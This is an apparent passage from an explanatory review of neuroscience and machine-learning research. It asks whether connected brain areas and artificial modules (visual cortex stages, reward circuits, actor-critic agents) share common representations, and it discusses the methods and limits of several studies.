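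The researchers then checked whether weights fitted to one period also worked in another. They divided the correlation these weights captured in the second period by the correlation captured by weights fitted to that period, so a score of 1 would mean the same patterns were involved in both. Weights from late in the stimulus scored 0.94 in the middle of it, so the method could detect stable patterns. Weights from the early forward period scored only 0.36 when the screen was blank. The same neurons took part in both directions but in different combinations.

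For V1 and V2, the feedback period was also the period with no stimulus, which might have changed the patterns. Recordings from V1 and V4 in two awake monkeys reduce this concern, because feedback came to dominate while the stripes were still visible. The early weights scored 0.27 in the next part of the stimulus period. Semedo and colleagues note that the feedback was less precisely timed than the forward signal and may have travelled through intermediate areas or come from a more distant area that projects to both recorded areas.

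If the forward and feedback channels are separate, V2 or V4 can influence V1 without directly altering what V1 sends forward. But in that case, even two neighbouring areas do not use a single format for everything they exchange.

*Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* tested influence directly by briefly silencing either V1 or a higher visual area called LM in mice while recording the other. Each area affected the other, and which neurons were affected changed within 100 milliseconds. Feedback from LM changed even faster when the visual stimulus predicted a reward. A map fitted between two areas at one moment may therefore fail shortly afterwards or in a different task.

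### Matching layers to areas

Artificial image networks also process pictures in stages, which makes them a natural model of the ventral pathway. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues showed that networks trained to recognise objects could predict the responses of neurons in higher visual areas, although nobody had designed the networks' features to match the brain. The last layers best predicted responses in IT, and intermediate layers predicted responses in V4.

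Later studies mostly compared already trained networks that differed in design, training and data at once, so they could not determine which of these made a network resemble the brain. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch to vary these factors separately. They compared the networks with brain scans of eight people, who had each viewed 10,000 scenes, and with magnetic recordings of four people, which track the timing of brain activity more precisely.

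To compare a layer with the brain, they fitted a linear map *W* from the layer's activity *X* to the brain activity *Y* by minimising

$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where λ penalises large weights. The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity for images left out of the fitting. The researchers also found the layer that best predicted each brain region and checked whether later layers matched regions farther from V1.

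They did, but only loosely, with a correlation of 0.38, perhaps partly because distance from V1 is a crude measure of a region's place in the hierarchy. The order in time matched better, with early layers best predicting early brain responses and late layers best predicting late ones. The paper gives this correlation as 0.96 in its text and 0.84 in a caption.

Training raised the average encoding score from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best-predicted location reached 0.45. These scores are correlations, so 0.45 corresponds to about 20 per cent of the variance and 0.09 to less than 1 per cent. The early visual areas reached half their final score sooner in training than the prefrontal areas did. Larger networks also scored higher, though going from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the score only from 0.096 to 0.107. Raugel and colleagues also trained three networks of identical design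 on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope pictures of cells. They conclude that ordinary photographs contribute to brain-like representations, as do network size and amount of training.

Encoding scores can make a network look more brain-like than it is. If a layer has more features than there are images, a regression can usually fit any brain response exactly, even pure noise. Testing on new images exposes this failure, but it doesn't correct for the regression's ability to give a large weight to a feature that accounts for only a thousandth of a layer's activity. A layer with many varied features can therefore predict a brain area well even if the two organise images quite differently. The untrained DINOv3 already reached a third of the trained network's average score. Larger networks also give the regression more features to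 use, so the small effect of size is harder to interpret than the effects of training and image type, which the researchers measured in networks of the same design. Studies that report the best of many layers also need the shuffling correction described earlier.

A different approach is to identify which parts of a network's representation predict the brain. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) broke the representation of each of 162 vision models into dimensions with symmetric non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates a table of similarities between images as *HH*ᵀ, where *H* has no negative entries and each of its columns scores every image on one dimension. Two images are similar if they score highly on the same dimensions.

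Many dimensions recurred across models that had never interacted. These recurring dimensions mostly separated object categories, and they predicted both IT activity in macaques and people's similarity judgements better than dimensions specific to one model. The model-specific dimensions were more related to low-level visual properties. But they contributed just as much to each model's overall geometry, so a measure such as RSA would give a lot of weight to dimensions that the models do not share.

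### Two pathways from one objective

The visual cortex also has a dorsal pathway, which runs alongside the ventral pathway and supports motion perception and movement control. One explanation for this division is that each pathway serves its own task. In *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021) tested whether a single objective could produce both pathways.

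They trained networks on videos of human actions using contrastive predictive coding, in which the network receives the beginning of a clip and has to pick out its own representation of what comes next from a set of alternatives. One version had a single pathway. The other split after the first layer into two pathways of identical design, each half as wide, which joined again at the end. The objective did not specify what either pathway should represent.

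The researchers used RSA to compare each layer with recordings from five visual areas of mice watching natural films. The single-pathway network resembled the ventral areas but not the dorsal ones. In the two-pathway network, one pathway became more like the ventral areas and the other more like the dorsal areas. The ventral-like pathway was better at recognising objects in photographs. The dorsal-like pathway was better at judging which of four directions a cloud of dots was moving in. It still got just under 40 per cent right when only 20 per cent of the dots moved together.

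Extra capacity cannot explain the split, because the two-pathway network had fewer parameters than the other network (285,000 against 435,000) and predicted the videos about equally well. Separate pathways alone did not produce the split either, since both pathways became ventral-like when the researchers trained the same two-pathway design to name the action in each video.

Bakhtiari and colleagues suggest that prediction requires two incompatible abstractions. To follow an object, a network has to represent its shape and its motion independently of each other. In a single pathway, the two abstractions interfere and the network learns mainly shape, perhaps because that reduces the error more. This resembles the interference between tasks that led artificial modules to specialise, except that here both abstractions serve one task. The researchers did not test the explanation with artificial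 videos that varied shape and motion separately.

The match with the brain is also weaker than the summary "ventral and dorsal" implies. The division into two pathways is less clear in mice than in primates. The evidence for a dorsal match comes mostly from one area, VISam, where the network with two pathways scored much higher than the network with one. In the other dorsal area, the two networks' best scores were about the same.

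Studies of humans give broadly similar results but suggest a different mechanism. *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex* (Finzi, Margalit and colleagues) found that models trained on the separate tasks attributed to each pathway predicted brain scans poorly. A self-supervised network that was also trained to make neighbouring units respond alike predicted the scans better and reproduced the spatial separation of the pathways. The brain's pathways might therefore be separate because of a constraint on how neurons are arranged. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) also finds two routes through the cortex when people view scenes.

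### Likeness without a connection

Evidence from the visual system thus better supports abstraction in stages, with narrow sharing between them, than a single code shared by all its areas. It is much harder to determine how much of this sharing comes from the coupling between areas, because V1 and V2 also receive related input, develop under the same genes and visual experience, and have evolved together. An uncoupled control would need a V2 that developed in the same brain with the same input but without its connections to V1, but cutting those connections would also remove most of V2's input.

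Studies of moment-to-moment coupling can partly control for the stimulus. When Semedo paired V1 activity from one presentation of the stripes with V2 activity from another, the prediction of V2 fell to zero, so the stimulus alone did not produce the relationship. Analyses that do not control for the stimulus can be misleading. *Trial-by-trial inter-areal interactions in visual cortex* found that V1 and V4 activity in monkeys predicted each other more strongly without this control.

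Shuffling presentations cannot show whether years of interaction made the areas' representations more alike. Comparing animals gives some indication, because their brains are not connected to each other. As a check on their method, Bakhtiari and colleagues compared visual areas across mice and found the highest similarity between the same area in different animals. An area's position in the hierarchy apparently matters more for its representation's geometry than its connection to a neighbouring stage.

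*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) aligned brain activity from different people who had viewed natural scenes. It found that they shared dimensions across almost the whole measurable range, from the largest patterns of activity to ones ranked thousands of times lower. This is far more than the two dimensions that linked V1 to V2, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the V1-V2 figure describes fluctuations around the response to a single pattern rather than responses to many scenes.

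A more direct comparison would be to show two animals the same images, then fit maps from V1 to V2 within each animal and from one animal's V1 to the other's V2. If the maps across animals predicted average responses just as well, common input and development would be enough to explain the similarity between the two areas. If the map within an animal did better, the difference would be an upper limit on what that animal's own connections had contributed, because V1 and V2 in the same animal also share a history that areas in different animals do not.

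## Reward circuits and actor–critic networks

Modules in the brain's reward system send each other detailed patterns of activity, as V1 does to V2, but many of them also receive a much simpler signal that indicates whether events are going better or worse than expected. This signal changes the connections between neurons, so it couples the modules through learning. The reward system would be a good example of a shared abstraction if modules that learned from this signal came to represent reward in the same way.

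### The circuit and its teaching signal

The signal comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, many of them in the ventral tegmental area. A large share of their axons run to the striatum. Researchers associate its lower part, the ventral striatum, with predicting reward, and its upper part, the dorsal striatum, with selecting actions. Two areas at the front of the cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex just above the eyes and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex near the midline, also respond to reward.

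Each region of the cortex projects mostly to its own part of the striatum, which sends signals back to the cortex through other structures. These loops run partly in parallel, so different parts of the striatum receive different information. Dopamine is less selective, because the axon of one dopamine neuron can branch through about a cubic millimetre of striatum and reach many neurons with different inputs.

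In the standard theory, dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Here *r* is the reward received in this step, *V*(*s*) is the future reward expected in the state the animal has just left, and *V*(*s*′) is the future reward expected in its new state. The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose an animal hears a tone with a value of 0.5, then sees a light with a value of 0.8, before any reward arrives. If γ is 0.9, the error δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. The situation has improved, so the animal raises the tone's value by the error times the learning rate. If that rate is 0.1, the new value is 0.522. If juice worth 1 then follows the light and the trial ends, δ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the trial ends without juice, δ is −0.8, and the light's value falls.

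Actor–critic learning uses this error to train two modules. The critic learns the values, *V*. The actor learns to make the preceding action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one.

### A common currency

The formula has a single *r*, so a learner that uses it for food, water and money must put all three on one scale. Such a scale could also guide choices. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) explains that internally consistent choices mathematically require a common scale. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea cannot be ranking the drinks by a single number.

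In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) argue that the brain has a common currency, with a few areas that appear to encode value on a common scale. Their meta-analysis identifies part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as the main one. If they are right, value is an abstraction in the sense used earlier, because its representation stays the same when the kind of good changes.

Several brain-imaging studies support this view. According to the review *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024), Chib and colleagues found one region of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that tracked the value people assigned to money, trinkets and snacks. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* (2022) describes a meta-analysis that linked value to activity in four regions, but the link held for each type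 of reward separately only in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In a study cited in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), the back of this area tracked the rate at which people traded money for the sight of attractive faces.

However, a scanner averages over a very large number of neurons, so money and snacks could activate the same spot through different neurons. *Common Sense in Choice* (Shuster and Levy, 2018) came closer to testing for abstraction. People chose between a safe option and a lottery presented either visually or aurally. A classifier trained to read value from brain activity on the visual trials also worked on the auditory trials, and vice versa. The visual and auditory cortices were also sensitive to value, but in ways specific to each sense. The experiment varied how people learned about the lotteries, so it does not show that the same code covers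 different kinds of good.

According to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), researchers recording from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices have found three groups of neurons. The first group encodes the value of a particular juice on offer, the second encodes which juice the monkey chose, and the third encodes the value of the chosen juice. The third group is the best candidate for a common currency, because its activity follows value whichever juice the monkey picks.

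It is less clear how much choices depend on this area. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites electrical stimulation experiments that causally linked the values encoded there to choices. But in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), inactivating the medial part of the area did not affect choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) reports that lesions and inactivation have given conflicting results. It adds that the medial prefrontal cortex, part of the dorsal striatum and part of the thalamus also represent value, and that interfering with any of them influences decisions.

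### The case against a common scale

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but doubt that it normally chooses this way. They also accept that the activity of many neurons correlates with value. But they object that experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choice will correlate with value too. The activity may instead reflect attention, arousal or the vigour of a planned movement.

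A neuron's response to a reward also often depends on what else is available. In an experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. The neurons might have been adjusting a limited range of firing rates to the rewards on offer. Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to interpret the neurons' activity as a preference between the current options. On that interpretation, the activity reflects the result of a comparison, so it cannot be the common scale on which the comparison was made.

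Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, based on addition, of whether neural activity encodes value. In an experiment by Rich and Wallis, a classifier could tell from orbitofrontal activity which of four amounts of juice a picture stood for. But the activity might have encoded four separate identities rather than positions on a scale. If it encodes value, a new combination of two offers of 0.05 ml should produce about the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this. Neurons that encoded only the volume of juice would also pass, so a convincing test would have to combine different goods.

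They also argue that the brain can learn to choose without learning the value of each action. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor may learn to always choose the third action, with internal weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves optimally, but its weights do not show that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first. The critic does not contain this information either, because it learns only the expected reward for the state as a whole.

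Some human choices fit this account. In a study by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned to choose the better option in each of two pairs, one whose options sometimes gave a reward and one whose options sometimes brought a punishment. Later, they tended to prefer the better punishing option to the worse rewarding option, although the rewarding option was clearly worth more. An actor would do the same, because it would have learned to choose the first and avoid the second. A learner that stored each option's value relative to the average of its pair would also do the same, so the result is better evidence against values stored on a fixed common scale than against stored values of any kind.

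### Reward signals across the brain

In 2025, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience laboratories, published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice. The mice turned a small wheel to move a striped pattern to the centre of a screen and received water when they were right. Signals about the pattern were fairly restricted at first, but activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. Responses to the reward were also widespread, which makes it harder to identify a single area as the site of a common currency.

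These recordings make it risky to conclude that an area represents value just because its activity follows reward. They are also weak evidence that areas share a common representation. When a mouse receives water, it licks, swallows and becomes more alert, and each of these can affect many areas. Two areas could both respond to reward, one because it represents the taste of water and the other because it represents tongue movement. Testing for a common code between the areas, ideally with several kinds of reward, would help to rule this out.

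### Optimistic and pessimistic dopamine neurons

The dopamine signal also varies from neuron to neuron. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, started from an artificial intelligence method that learns many predictions of the same reward. Some are optimistic and others pessimistic, and together they describe the whole range of possible rewards.

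The differences arise from how strongly each channel responds to positive and negative errors. Suppose a cue predicts either no reward or 10 drops of juice, with equal probability. A channel that weights both kinds of error equally settles on a prediction of 5. If a channel gives positive errors three times as much weight as negative ones, its prediction *V* stops changing on average when 3 × (10 − *V*) = *V*, so *V* is 7.5. Giving negative errors three times as much weight results in a prediction of 2.5. An unexpected reward of 6 drops then produces an error of −1.5 in the optimistic channel and +3.5 in the pessimistic one.

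Dabney and colleagues looked for such differences in recordings from the ventral tegmental area of mice that received seven different amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each neuron, they estimated the reversal point, the amount at which its response changed from a decrease in firing to an increase. The standard theory predicts the same reversal point for every neuron, but the reversal points differed widely. When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it.

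A neuron's reversal point in half of the trials predicted its reversal point in the other half (*r* = 0.58), so noise does not explain the result. Differences between animals do not explain it either. In the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of the 16 neurons increased their activity in response to 5 microlitres, while 5 neurons decreased theirs. The neurons with higher reversal points also responded relatively more strongly to positive errors, as the theory predicts.

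In another task, odours signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of reward. In ten of 31 dopamine neurons, the response to the 50 per cent odour was significantly closer to the response to the 90 per cent odour, and in nine it was significantly closer to the response to the 10 per cent odour. By chance, about three neurons would have differed significantly in either direction. Nearby neurons that probably supply predictions to the dopamine neurons varied in the same way.

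The optimistic and pessimistic neurons all responded to amounts of the same liquid, though each compared the reward with a different prediction, so their diversity does not count against a common currency. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a similar range of predictions in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, which persisted when the features of the stimuli changed. The cortex might have received its predictions from the dopamine system, but it could also have learned them separately from the same rewards.

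### Errors for separate features

Dopamine neurons can also respond to things that seem to have little to do with reward. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes how Ben Engelhard brought puzzling recordings of these neurons to Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton University, whose best advice was to fit them to the standard model. The recordings came from mice in a virtual maze, where towers appeared on the left and right of a corridor and the mice earned a reward by turning to the side with more towers. In the corridor, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, others to the direction it was facing, and others to towers on one side. Their responses to the reward itself were much more alike.

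The prediction error may be divided among the neurons. Suppose the brain estimates value by adding up *N* features of the situation, φᵢ, each multiplied by a weight *w*ᵢ. If each dopamine neuron receives only one feature, its error is

$$\delta_i=\frac{r}{N}+w_i\big[\gamma\varphi_i(s')-\varphi_i(s)\big]$$

These errors add up to the original δ. For example, suppose γ is 1, no reward has arrived, and there are two features. If position raises the expected reward by 0.2 and a tower on the wrong side lowers it by 0.1, one neuron signals +0.2 and the other −0.1, giving a δ of +0.1. Only the reward term is the same for every neuron, which explains why the responses become more alike when the reward arrives.

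Ordinary sensory neurons might also respond to towers on one side, but these neurons' responses depended on what the tower implied about reward. Neurons that preferred one side responded much more strongly to a new tower there when most earlier towers had been on that side, so that the new one made a correct turn more likely, than when most had been on the other side.

The feature-specific and distributional accounts are compatible, because all the neurons can respond more to a reward than to its absence and still differ in whether they treat a small reward as better or worse than expected. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) judge that the original theory is probably too simple, but that an extended concept of prediction error can explain much of the contrary evidence.

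In the feature-specific account, the dopamine neurons carry a shared abstraction only as a group. A downstream neuron that receives a mixture of their signals gets approximately the standard reward prediction error, while one that receives input from only one dopamine neuron learns mainly about position or towers. How widely the dopamine neurons branch therefore affects the extent to which downstream neurons share the same teaching signal.

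### Actor and critic in the striatum

If the same error trains a critic and an actor in the brain, the two might occupy different parts of the striatum. O'Doherty and colleagues tested this with brain scans in 2004. In one condition, people chose between pictures that predicted juice with different probabilities. In the other, a computer chose for them, so they could learn to predict the juice but had no choices to learn. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction error in both conditions, as activity in a critic should. Activity in the dorsal striatum followed it mainly when people made the choices, which fits an actor.

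The study is evidence that the two parts have different functions, but it measured error signals and did not compare what each part represents about the pictures. The two parts could therefore use the same description of the situation, or each could build its own. In artificial agents, researchers can compare the actor's and critic's representations directly.

### Separating an artificial actor from its critic

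Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 16 video games, each with 200 training levels that differed in appearance and layout. Each agent had two versions, one in which the actor and the critic shared the layers that process the image and one in which they had separate layers.

Even with separate layers, the two modules still affect each other. PPO, the learning method used for the main figures, adjusts the actor according to an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. The actor's choices in turn determine which parts of the game both modules receive as input.

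After training, the researchers estimated how much information each module's representation carried about several variables. The table shows how these estimates changed when the modules had separate representations instead of a shared one.

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
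| The module's own representation at the next moment | −96% | +324% |

The largest difference by far is in the last row, which measures how much information each representation carries about its own next state. The actor had only 4 per cent as much of this information as the shared representation, while the critic had more than four times as much as the shared representation. The critic therefore had roughly a hundred times as much as the actor. Both modules had similar amounts of information about future reward, so this variable may be a common referent. But mutual information does not depend on how a module encodes a variable, so these figures cannot show whether the actor and the critic encode future reward in the same way.

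The agents with separate layers outperformed even a shared network with four times as many parameters, so the extra parameters that separate layers add do not explain their better performance.

### The assembly line

Garcin and colleagues explain the specialisation using the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. Each level has its own specifications, number of parts and order of parts. The agent sees the specifications and the parts on the line, then accepts or rejects the next part. It receives a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode.

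The best actor needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". Its current state does not help predict its next one, because a defect in one part does not predict a defect in the next.

The best critic predicts the total future reward. This total equals the number of parts left if every correct decision earns 1 point, the agent makes no mistakes, and later rewards count fully. The critic's states therefore count down, for example from 4 to 1, and each state determines the next. They also carry information about the level, since only a level with at least four parts can produce a 4.

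The two representations have almost nothing in common. An agent given only the number of parts remaining cannot determine whether the next one is defective. According to Garcin and colleagues, its best policy would be to reject every part, which keeps the episode from ending early. Neither this countdown nor the actor's two states can be computed from the other, because each lacks the information the other contains.

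From this, the researchers infer that a shared representation can rarely be optimal for both modules. This conclusion depends on their definition of an optimal representation as the smallest one that loses no performance. A larger shared layer could hold both the countdown and the decision, and each module could ignore what it did not need. Sharing would therefore save little in this example, unlike in the routing networks discussed earlier.

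Extra information can also harm the actor. An actor that recognises its training levels might learn that three parts on the line mean level 1, and that in level 1 it should reject the triangle. This rule would fail in a new level. Garcin and colleagues show that the difference between average performance on the training levels and on all levels is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}$$

where *I*(*Z_A*; *L*) is the actor's information about the level, |*L*| is the number of training levels and *D* sets the range of possible values. If everything else stays the same, 20 per cent less information lowers this limit by about 11 per cent. The actual difference could be far below the limit, so the formula gives a reason to expect better generalisation but does not predict how much better.

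The effect of separation on level information also depends on the learning method. With PPO, the actor extracted 65 per cent of the available level information without separation and 52 per cent with it. With a related method called PPG, separation raised the figure from 70 to about 76 per cent. PPG also trains the actor's layers to predict value, which partly undoes the division of work. Even so, the PPG critic extracted more level information than the actor, about 82 per cent.

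### How the critic steers the actor

The rise in the actor's information about future reward is surprising because separate PPO actors aren't trained to predict it. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. Learning from the critic's errors might make the actor better at extracting this information from the image, or the critic might push the actor towards parts of the game where the images contain more of it.

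To distinguish these explanations, they divided the information about future reward in the actor's representation by the amount available in the images. This fraction was 89 per cent when the actor shared layers with the critic and 90 per cent when it did not. Sharing layers therefore did not make the actor better at extracting the information, and the increase must have come mostly from its images containing more of it.

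The researchers also gave the critic an additional objective, MICo, which arranges its representation according to differences in value. This objective generally made the agents perform worse, but in most cases the images they encountered contained more information about value, although the actor's objective had not changed. The critic can thus influence what the actor learns by changing where the agent goes, much as the chaser and the explorer influenced each other by moving.

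Some information may also pass directly from the critic to the actor. When the critic was trained with the MICo objective, the share of level information that the PPO actor extracted rose from 52 to 60 per cent, while the amount available in the images did not change significantly. The evidence against transfer is therefore stronger for information about future reward than for the critic's representation as a whole.

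### One module for each need

An actor and a critic have different jobs but learn from the same reward, while modules in other systems can have different rewards. In 2023, Dulberg and colleagues simulated agents that moved around a grid and had to keep several internal resources, comparable to food and water, near their ideal levels. One type of agent had a single network, trained on a combined measure of how well it was meeting all its needs. The other had a separate network for each need and took the action with the highest total score across the networks.

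The modular agents kept their resources closer to the ideal levels, and their advantage was clearest when they had many needs or the environment changed. They also explored more without instruction, because a change in the most urgent need could take them to a new part of the grid. Putting all rewards on a single scale from the start of learning is therefore not always best.

The modules in these agents still needed a common scale for their outputs. Suppose the food module gives "left" a score of 3 and "right" a score of 1, while the water module gives them 0 and 4. The totals are 3 and 5, so the agent goes right. If the water module used units ten times as large, its scores would be 0 and 0.4, the totals would be 3 and 1.4, and the agent would go left. The modules have to use the same units, but they do not need to represent the grid in the same way. Similarly, a common currency in the brain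 might exist only where signals from different systems meet.

### What a common error signal leaves open

A teaching signal can train a module to learn by a different method. In 2018, Wang and colleagues used prediction errors to train a recurrent network on many related tasks, such as repeatedly choosing between two options with unknown chances of reward. After they froze the network's weights, its choices in a new task still shifted towards the better option as rewards came in, because its activity kept track of recent choices and their results.

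Wang and colleagues proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex by slowly changing its connections over many tasks, until the cortex can adapt quickly through its activity alone. This fast learning can follow a different rule from the one that produced it. In one simulation, the trained network's choices took account of the structure of its task, although the training method used no model of that structure.

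Two modules can also acquire different values from the same errors. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (2025) includes a model with two sets of values, one for each of the two main types of output neuron in the striatum. A single error, based on the sum of both values, updates both sets, but the two sets weight positive and negative errors differently. For example, the first value might change by 0.3 times a positive error and 0.1 times a negative one, and the second by 0.1 times a positive error and 0.3 times a negative one. If both values start at 0, a reward of 1 raises them to 0.3 and 0.1. If the next trial brings no reward, the error is −0.4, and the values become 0.26 and −0.02.

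Even modules that learn the same values need not have a common code. Suppose a module predicts value as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where the *x*s are the activity of two neurons, and changes each weight in proportion to δ times that neuron's activity. Suppose a second module is identical except that the two neurons, along with their weights, are swapped. Both modules predict the same value for every input, so they produce the same errors, and after each update the second module's weights are still a swapped copy of the first's. The teaching signal would therefore never align their codes. It can coordinate modules by signalling whether the outcome was better than expected, but a common representation has to come from something else, such as shared inputs, shared weights or a need to read each other's activity.
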